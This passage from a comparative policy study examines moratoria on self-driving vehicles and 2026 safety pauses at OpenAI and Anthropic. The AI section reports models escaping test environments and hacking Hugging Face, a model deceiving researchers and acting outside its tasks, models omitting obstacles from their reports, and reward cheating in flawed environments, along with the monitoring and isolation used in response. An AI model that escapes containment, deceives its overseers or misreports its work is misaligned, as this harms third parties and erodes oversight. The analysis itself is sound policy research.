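The rules are binding by most of the tests applied to other pauses. They cover every developer that wants to run self-driving vehicles on California's public roads, and violators can lose their permits. The DMV decides who gets a permit, and it can repeal the requirements only through formal rulemaking. Some provisions took effect at once and others later in the year, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the DMV will enforce them.

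Opposition to driverless trucks continues. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described public wariness, political resistance and lawsuits as companies moved from testing to commercial use.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo's freeway incidents show how hard it can be to tell whether a suspended company has fixed its problem. In May 2026, several of its driverless taxis entered freeway sections closed for construction. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. By July 29 it was beginning to return to freeways, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

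Despite the fix, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

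On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated incursions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo can still use city streets and can test on freeways with a trained employee at the wheel.

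Waymo went further than the DMV required and paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company pointed out that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a full suspension could cause some injuries by sending passengers back to ordinary taxis. But cars with a good average across all driving conditions can still be dangerous in one of them, and here the people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo. It would be more proportionate for the DMV to restrict only freeway driving, because passengers could still take the trips on which Waymo's record was better.

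The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. It wants evidence that the cars can reliably recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has given no timeline, and the restriction appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. The DMV had already accepted one set of corrections that failed, so it has good reason to ask for more proof this time.

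The table compares these suspensions with the bar on heavy vehicles.

| Stop | Who imposed it | How it ended | Rule for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2017 | Uber | Uber resumed after about three days | None |
| Uber, March 2018 | Uber everywhere; Arizona's governor in that state | Uber resumed in Pittsburgh after nine months and left Arizona | Voluntary guidance in Pennsylvania |
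| Cruise, October 2023 | DMV in California; Cruise elsewhere | General Motors left the robotaxi business | None directly; wider complaints about robotaxis led to AB 1777 |
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | Waymo, with DMV restrictions | Waymo resumed by late July | None |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | DMV in California; Waymo elsewhere | Unresolved | None so far |
| All heavy driverless vehicles, from 2014 | DMV | DMV lifted the bar in April 2026 | Binding regulations |

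### Does a permit agency explain the difference between states?

California has had a standing agency that issues permits for self-driving vehicles since 2014, while Arizona and Pennsylvania had no such agency in 2018. This difference may explain why California ended up with binding rules and the other two states had none at that point.

A permit agency helps with suspensions. The DMV could stop Cruise within about three weeks of the accident and Waymo within a week, and it could set conditions for their return. Pennsylvania's officials could only wait for Uber to come back and hope it would cooperate. Arizona had no permit system either, but it suspended Uber in eight days because the governor wanted to. However, it had no process for deciding what Uber, or anyone else, would have to do before testing again.

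An agency also makes it easier to write general rules. California's legislature had already ordered the DMV to regulate self-driving vehicles, so the DMV could adopt the 2026 regulations without a new legislative vote on each provision. In Pennsylvania, supporters of regulation had to get a bill through a committee that had let an earlier one die.

The explanation has limits. The DMV had the authority to write rules for heavy vehicles but took more than a decade to use it, so an agency with the power to act may still have little reason to hurry. Texas regulated lightly for years, then passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially, which suggests that a legislature can create a permit system when it wants one.

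California set up its permit system because its legislators wanted oversight, and Arizona avoided one because its governor wanted to attract companies. These political preferences could also have produced the later differences between the states, and three states are too few to separate their effect from the agency's.

A permit also does not guarantee safety. California had given Uber a testing permit a year before the Tempe crash. The NTSB praised the state's approach but cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured whether state testing rules made testing safer. California requires companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengage, and the NTSB noted a criticism that a company could improve its figures by leaving the system in control where a more cautious developer would have it hand control back to a human.

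### Did strict permits send testing elsewhere?

Opponents of strict permits argue that companies will move to states with looser rules, as Uber did. In December 2016 it began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a human was always monitoring the car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company "with open arms and open roads", as Aupperlee recalled.

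Fifteen months later, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian there. The move may not have caused her death, because Uber had obtained a California permit in the meantime and might have made the same mistakes in San Francisco. But moving let Uber escape a dispute over its permit and test its cars where nobody reviewed its precautions.

Most developers stayed in California. In January 2019, 62 companies held permits to test there, roughly ten times as many as were testing later that year in Pennsylvania, where permits were optional. A permit does not show how much a company drives, but the number of permits suggests that few companies left because of the paperwork. California's engineers, customers and large cities probably mattered more to developers than lighter rules.

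The claim is stronger for vehicles with no driver inside. In January 2019, only Waymo had permission to test them in California. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, but could not charge for such rides in San Francisco until August 2023. The evidence is clearer still for trucks, since California companies developing self-driving trucks had to test them in states such as Texas and Arizona. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Texas also has busy freight routes and long, straight highways, so some of this work would have gone there anyway.

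Strict regulation in one state can also slow a company down in others. Both Cruise and Waymo responded to California's orders by also stopping in states where no regulator had told them to. They may have feared that another incident would hurt their chances of returning to California, or recognised that the same software had the same faults in Phoenix. This effect can be temporary. Cruise returned to the road in Arizona and Texas, with safety drivers, months before it went back to the San Francisco Bay Area.

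## Pauses by AI companies and what followed them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work because of safety concerns. Within weeks, they had resumed most of the work they stopped that summer, and each company judged for itself whether it had met its own conditions. As of early December, none of these pauses appears to have led to a binding rule. Each company paused only its own work, so rivals could continue theirs.

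### Two pauses that never started

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. No leading developer stopped, and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

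Companies lost nothing by ignoring the letter, and any company that paused alone would have given up part of its lead. The signatories had no way to get every developer to stop on the same day.

Later that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor. This conditional pause did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic removed it in February 2026 without having used it.

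A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that any one company could slow down without regulation.

The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone does not reduce the risk from its rivals' models. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop would always matter most when the company had the most to lose by stopping. The board member's comparison to Odysseus also counts against the change, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast in the expectation that he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them.

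Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. His assurance is weaker than the 2023 commitment, under which training stopped if safety was in doubt at the threshold. Training now continues unless Anthropic's leaders conclude that safety is impossible.

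### OpenAI stops for two weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

The tests had stopped and restarted once before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models caused an outage in the company's own research systems in early July. Testing resumed after engineers closed some of the gaps, and the break-in followed within days. One internal team had seen worrying behaviour in late May, but the people handling the outage did not understand how far it had gone.

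OpenAI had a second reason to slow down after it determined on August 7 that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

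OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

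Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under tighter controls, and OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems. The two-week pause appears to have ended by August 18, when the company described it in detail.

To restart, OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky work and automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models used tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

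OpenAI both wrote these requirements and decided that it had met them. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experiments. It then judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The launch came just over six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

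The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated why the models had misbehaved. OpenAI also ran its own investigation, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood published their findings two days before the large run restarted. OpenAI did not say that any of the three outside organizations had approved the restart.

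OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer in the most important respect, which was whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The pause can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributed it to several long-running projects. Some tests also suggested that Astra posed a different kind of risk, since it was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

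The episode is evidence that a company can write a threshold in advance and act on it. OpenAI did so six months after Anthropic argued against keeping a similar commitment. But on the day OpenAI described its pause, it also said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that has just learned how burdensome its own rule is can choose a weaker one, although OpenAI presented the revision as a way to extend its safeguards.

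### A cancelled model and its successor

In September, within about a month of the restart, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If this was a new incident, as the date suggests, the August requirements had not fully solved the problem they addressed.

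At the end of that month, news reports revealed that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

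OpenAI abandoned only one model in this case and continued the line of work. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had stopped it from finishing a task.

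OpenAI cancelled one model that did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, then released another that did worse on two tests. The second model's faults may well have been milder, and OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduced the omissions. But both times the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't easily tell how poor the results must be for it to cancel a model.

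Cancelling a finished model is still a bigger sacrifice than pausing for two weeks. OpenAI dropped a product it had planned to sell within weeks, and its stated reason was embarrassing.

### Anthropic's halts in spring and summer

In April 2026, before any of the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. This was the company's most methodical stop, but it received less attention. An environment is a set of practice tasks with a way of scoring them. Anthropic had been producing new ones faster than it could check them, and some let a model score well by cheating. The company had also found that some runs accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which it avoids because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

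During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after fixing them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer.

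These conditions for ending a pause are clearer than those most governments wrote for their own pauses. They did not prevent the July incidents because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had also taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests.

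In response, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it also halted reinforcement learning on unreleased models in environments it considered higher-risk, while other training continued. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than the halt in Anthropic's own account.

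Anthropic resumed its internal tests after moving high-risk ones to stronger isolation and building software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. By August 31 it had resumed most reinforcement learning, though some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic decided what was ready to resume, and it restarted without waiting for the results of an independent review of the incidents that it planned to have METR conduct.

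Anthropic's outside tests had already resumed when Gizmodo reported that the company had given no date for lifting the pause on them. Anthropic reported the resumption in its post, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) confirmed it. Anthropic had asked the organisations involved to commit to cutting off internet access by default, checking that the test environment was sealed before each evaluation and monitoring every run.

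These practices come closer to a binding rule than anything else the companies' pauses produced. Testers need Anthropic's permission to use an unreleased model, so the company can refuse anyone who will not comply, much as an agency can withhold a permit. Anthropic says it also follows them internally, but for Anthropic they remain a soft rule. During the halt, outsiders could not check unreleased models for dangerous hacking skills, a drawback that a pause in training doesn't have.

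Anthropic disclosed all this late. In mid-August it published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop. Anthropic's halt to some training was probably already under way when the report came out. The halt was compatible with the report, since pausing some environments is not the same as pausing a model, but the public could not have known that both companies had stopped something.

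One experiment supports the decision to check environments so carefully. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments its reviews had caught. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before that training, and several models Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and does not think flawed environments are the only cause of such behaviour.

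### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic wanted mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

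Anthropic also had other restrictions in place, which some news coverage conflated with the delay to pretraining. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the software that detects attempts to misuse a model. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Delaying pretraining postpones a model that does not exist yet, while pausing release keeps an existing model from the public, though the company may still be able to use it.

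Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he named no measurement for judging that progress. Outside scrutiny has increased since the summer because Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can see more than any outsider could before, but Anthropic still decides when to restart, based on its own judgment of its progress.

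Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow a process in which AI models build ever better successors faster than people can check them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long.

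Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, and they closed up 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can't show why people bought, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

### The request to pause cryptography research

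In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. This would be the only one of these pauses that a government requested.

The two companies published a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government before publishing and did not name the algorithms. They did not announce a pause. They wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

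Restricting access partly achieves what the NSA reportedly wanted, so the companies may have accepted part of the request without calling it a pause. No legal order or penalty behind the request is publicly known.

An earlier suspension by either company would also have had limited effect, because the other would still have found weaknesses on its own. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories or one country.

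### Who decided when to restart

In each of the companies' own pauses, the company that stopped also judged when it could continue.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for restarting | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks or longer | OpenAI's new security and monitoring requirements | Largest run restarted August 28 |
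| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | New monitoring and isolation; commitments from outside testers | Tests and most training resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Release planned for October | None announced | Model cancelled; successor released in November |
| Anthropic, general release | Misuse classifiers below its standard | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers | No restart announced |
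| Anthropic, pretraining | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Due to continue until at least January 2027 |

### Restraint or marketing

Amodei bases his case for these measures on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic. The summer's events only weakly support the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training, tightened monitoring and turned to METR, but both had also just had similar incidents, which would explain their similar responses without any competition between them. OpenAI was also the first to announce a pause.

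Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused both companies of only claiming to support a slowdown while they continued to train new models. In this view, even the break-ins were good publicity because they showed how powerful the models were, and calling for restraint let the companies look responsible while giving up little. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

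Publicity probably affected how the companies described their pauses, but it does less to explain why they paused. A company that mainly wanted credit would not have waited until the end of August to mention halting training, as Anthropic did, or cancelled a model for dishonesty. Pressure from staff is a more convincing motive. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought.

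A more serious difficulty is verifying that a pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if someone is willing to risk their career. The evaluators inside Anthropic could answer the question better if the company let them publish what they see.

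Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan in September that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that what matters is whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however long that takes. Her test is sensible, but applying it requires someone other than the company to decide what standard is reasonable.

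Others think the delays are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei replies, in effect, that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to twelve months.

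A six-week delay can matter a lot to competing AI companies but add little time for safety work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security may therefore matter more than the delay, provided they stay there.

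The fear of losing ground explains why neither company has stopped for longer. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, described the reasoning as a bet. If Anthropic believes that fast development has an 80% chance of going well under its own lead and a 60% chance under someone else's, stopping alone would lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

That conclusion assumes that rivals would ignore the stop. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, stopping becomes the better bet once the chance that rivals follow exceeds two-thirds. These figures are invented, and the result changes with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to an earlier step. He thinks that Anthropic pushes others to go faster by racing at the front, and that the safety practices it spreads are "woefully inadequate" compensation.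 If he is right, the 80% is too high.

Neither company seems to have lost its place among the leaders by pausing briefly in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, and no leading developer has tried one.

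## Which features went with binding rules

Most pauses that covered a whole group, such as every school in a state, ended in a binding rule. None of the pauses that stopped a single company did. Among the group-wide pauses, rules came most often when the activity could not resume until someone with the power to write a rule had done so. But Cambridge passed its ordinance without that condition, and Vermont has had the condition since 2020 without passing a general rule.

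The table shows the features of each pause that might have affected whether binding rules followed. The default column shows whether the work would be "allowed" or "barred" if nobody acted, and "unfunded" means it would be legal but could not get federal money. The table omits cancelled products, the shortest company pauses and calls for a pause that nobody heeded.

| Pause | Planned end | Default | Could its author write a binding rule? | Named drafter; time allowed | Leverage | Others in the field covered? | Evidence gathered | Outcome by early December 2026 |
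|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Condition | Allowed | No | NIH committee; no limit | None | Yes, by consent | Expert meeting | Binding for grant holders |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Date | Allowed | Yes | Review board; three-month pause | City law | Yes, in the city | Public hearings | Binding ordinance |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Condition | Unfunded | Yes | Advisory board and agencies; under a year | Grants | Partly | Commissioned risk study | Case-by-case review, binding for grant holders |
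| Gain of function, 2025 | Condition | Unfunded | Yes | White House science office; 120 days | Grants | Partly | None reported | Funding ban written; pause continues |
| California, officers' cameras | Date | Allowed | Yes | None | Court orders | Partly | None required | Lapse |
| Virginia, police | Condition | Barred | Yes | None | State law | Partly | None reported | Binding statute |
| Vermont, police | Condition | Barred | Yes | None | State law | Yes | None reported | Indefinite extension |
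| New Orleans, police | None stated | Barred | Yes | None | City law | Partly | None reported | Ordinance allowing limited use |
| New York, schools | Date and condition | Barred | Yes | State technology office; deadline in law | State law | Yes | Official study | Binding prohibition |
| Italy, shops and public bodies | Date | Allowed | Yes | None | Fines | Partly | None reported | Extended twice |
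| Heavy driverless vehicles, California | None stated | Barred | Yes | DMV; no limit | Permits | Yes | Tests in other states | Binding regulations |
| Amazon, police sales | Date | Allowed | No | None | Own sales | No | None reported | Indefinite extension |
| Microsoft, police sales | Condition | Allowed | No | None | Own sales | No | None reported | Still in force |
| Uber, Arizona | None stated | Barred for Uber | Unclear | None | Governor's order | No | Crash investigation | Uber left |
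| Cruise, California | Condition | Barred for Cruise | Yes | None | Permits | No | Investigations | Abandoned |
| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | Condition | Barred for Waymo | Yes | None | Permits | No | Waymo must supply it | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, training, summer 2026 | Condition | Allowed | No | None | Own work | No | Inside and outside inquiries | Resumed under its own rules |
| Anthropic, tests and training, summer 2026 | Condition | Allowed | No | None | Own work; testers' access | No | Internal review | Mostly resumed under its own rules |
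| Anthropic, pretraining | Date, extendable | Allowed | No | None | Own work | No | Under way | Unresolved |

Eight of the eleven group-wide pauses led to a binding rule for at least some of the people they covered. None of the eight single-company pauses has done so, though two are unresolved. That gap is too wide to be luck, but it isn't very surprising, because a company cannot write rules for its rivals, and a regulator that suspends one company can settle the matter with that company alone.

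The default also seems to matter. Six of the seven group-wide pauses where inaction left the activity barred or unfunded led to a rule, compared with two of the four where inaction left it allowed. Only one of the three group-wide pauses set to end purely on a date led to a rule, compared with seven of the other eight. But all three also had a permissive default, so the end date and the default may not be separate effects.

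All four pauses with a named drafter and a timetable produced a rule, and all four drafters ran late. In three of these cases the activity stayed barred or unfunded in the meantime, so the delay hurt people waiting to resume but barely reduced the chance of a rule. A deadline for the drafter seems useful mainly if the pause continues when the drafter misses it.

Of the six pauses started by people who could not write binding rules themselves, only the recombinant DNA pause led to such rules, because the scientists asked NIH to write guidelines and NIH paid for most of the research. Amazon and Microsoft also asked Congress to act, but Congress had no comparable reason to do so.

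### Congress and Cambridge, 1977

In early 1977 Congress and the Cambridge city council were dealing with the same research, and both could draw on the NIH Guidelines. Only Cambridge had stopped part of the work, which fits the idea that a pause puts pressure on whoever wants to resume.

Cambridge, however, formally had the weaker kind of pause, which would end on a set date and let the paused work resume unless the council acted. It worked because the universities could not count on the council to let the pause lapse.

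The two cases also contradict the hypothesis that gathering evidence leads to rules. Cambridge passed its ordinance before that year's reassuring findings about the risk came out. In Congress, opponents used those findings to argue against a law, so waiting for evidence helps supporters of a rule only if the evidence favours one.

### The two gain-of-function pauses

The 2014 and 2025 pauses are coded almost identically, yet one led to case-by-case review and the other to a funding ban. The features in the table may therefore help explain whether a rule appears, but they explain little about how strict it will be.

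An earlier pause in some of the same research shows why government leverage mattered. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) recount that 39 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium in January 2012, partly to explain the benefits of their work. They extended it indefinitely that March. In early 2013 they announced that they would resume work in countries with approved guidelines, although the risk assessment NIH had called for was unfinished. Critics thought the researchers had spent the time justifying themselves.

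This pause resembles the one in 1974, since in both cases scientists stopped voluntarily while governments worked on guidelines. But it left outsiders less confident, and the government imposed its own pause the following year after the laboratory accidents.

### California's cameras and New York's schools

California's and New York's bans on facial recognition fit the default hypothesis better than any other pair. California's ban on using it with police officers' cameras lapsed on its end date, while New York's ban on using it in schools lasted until an official made a decision.

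The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the restrictive default, because New York also had a drafter, a study and weaker opponents. Virginia's legislature faced police opposition and ordered no study, yet it passed a statute on police use within about a year of its ban taking effect. A restrictive default can apparently lead to a rule without the rest of New York's design.

Vermont is the counterexample to the hypothesis, because people who are content with a ban can leave it in place. A restrictive default makes it less likely that use of the technology will resume without regulation, but regulators may never adopt a rule.

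### Arizona's order to Uber and California's bar on trucks

Arizona's governor suspended only Uber, while California barred every heavy driverless vehicle. After Uber left Arizona, no company there was waiting for a state decision, and Uber's rivals kept testing. In California, every truck developer needed the same rules, so all had a reason to press for them.

A comparison within California is more convincing than one between California and Arizona, because the two states differ in so many ways. The California DMV barred heavy vehicles and suspended Cruise, using the same staff and much the same authority. The bar ended in regulations for all heavy vehicles, while the suspension ended with Cruise's exit. Whether a moratorium covers a whole class or one company therefore seems to matter even when the regulator stays the same, though the wider coverage did not make the DMV act quickly.

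A law article, *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), gives a reason early, broad pauses might help. It argues that agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, so they wait, and by the time they have it, the industry is strong enough to defeat them. The article uses self-driving vehicles as an example and proposes letting agencies impose moratoria while they run experiments.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* describes moratoria as a cure for weak agencies. California's bar on autonomous trucks partly supports this, because it kept developers from building a business on the state's roads and then defending it against regulation. Police facial recognition shows the opposite problem, because many departments already had suppliers and habits to defend before legislators acted. But the truck case also suggests that a moratorium can make it easier for slow agencies to delay.

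### The rival explanation: public demand

Perhaps the design of a pause doesn't matter much. Public fear could push politicians to adopt a strict pause and then a strict rule, without the terms of the pause affecting the rule. Cambridge's mayor wanted a total ban before the city had either a pause or an ordinance. The officials who wrote the 2026 gain-of-function ban had wanted to stop the research before they took office. Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their bans on police facial recognition when fear of crime was high.

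Demand alone, though, doesn't explain which moratoria were followed by binding rules, because strong demand has often produced none. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan 1997) describes how protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences meeting on recombinant DNA in March 1977, but Congress never passed a law.

Human cloning is a harder test for the rival explanation. When news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, broke in early 1997, members of both parties in Congress responded with many bills, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The first came within days, but none became law.

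Herzog and Parson report that President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off too. The biotechnology industry's association agreed immediately. A federal commission, which had 90 days to report, recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years. In 1998 a scientist announced that he intended to clone people before Congress could stop him, and a bill to make some cloning research a crime reached the Senate. Drug companies and medical organisations replied that voluntary moratoria and the Food and Drug Administration's authority already gave enough protection. Senators opposed to the bill blocked it with a filibuster.

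The voluntary pause on human cloning gave opponents of a binding rule an argument against it. A voluntary pause can calm people enough to weaken public demand for a law. Demand still had some effect, since several states restricted cloning and the Food and Drug Administration declared that cloning a person without its approval would be illegal. As with recombinant DNA, lower levels of government acted when Congress could not agree.

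Public demand alone also does not easily explain rules that passed after support for them had weakened. By 2022 support for limits on police facial recognition had weakened in both Virginia and California, but only Virginia, whose ban had no end date, passed a law on police use. The two states have different politics, but the default hypothesis predicts this difference.

Public demand probably explains much of why a pause begins and how strict its terms are. Those terms affect what survives once people lose interest. Nobody measured public opinion in the same way across these cases, so it is impossible to say how much of the result is due to demand and how much to the terms.

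### What other comparative studies found

Scholars have rarely compared moratoria. Herzog and Parson found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. One earlier study, *Moratoria in international politics* (Lieberman, Gray and Groom, 2012), compares the European Union's moratorium on genetically modified products with the international moratorium on commercial whaling. It describes both as among the most prominent of recent years.

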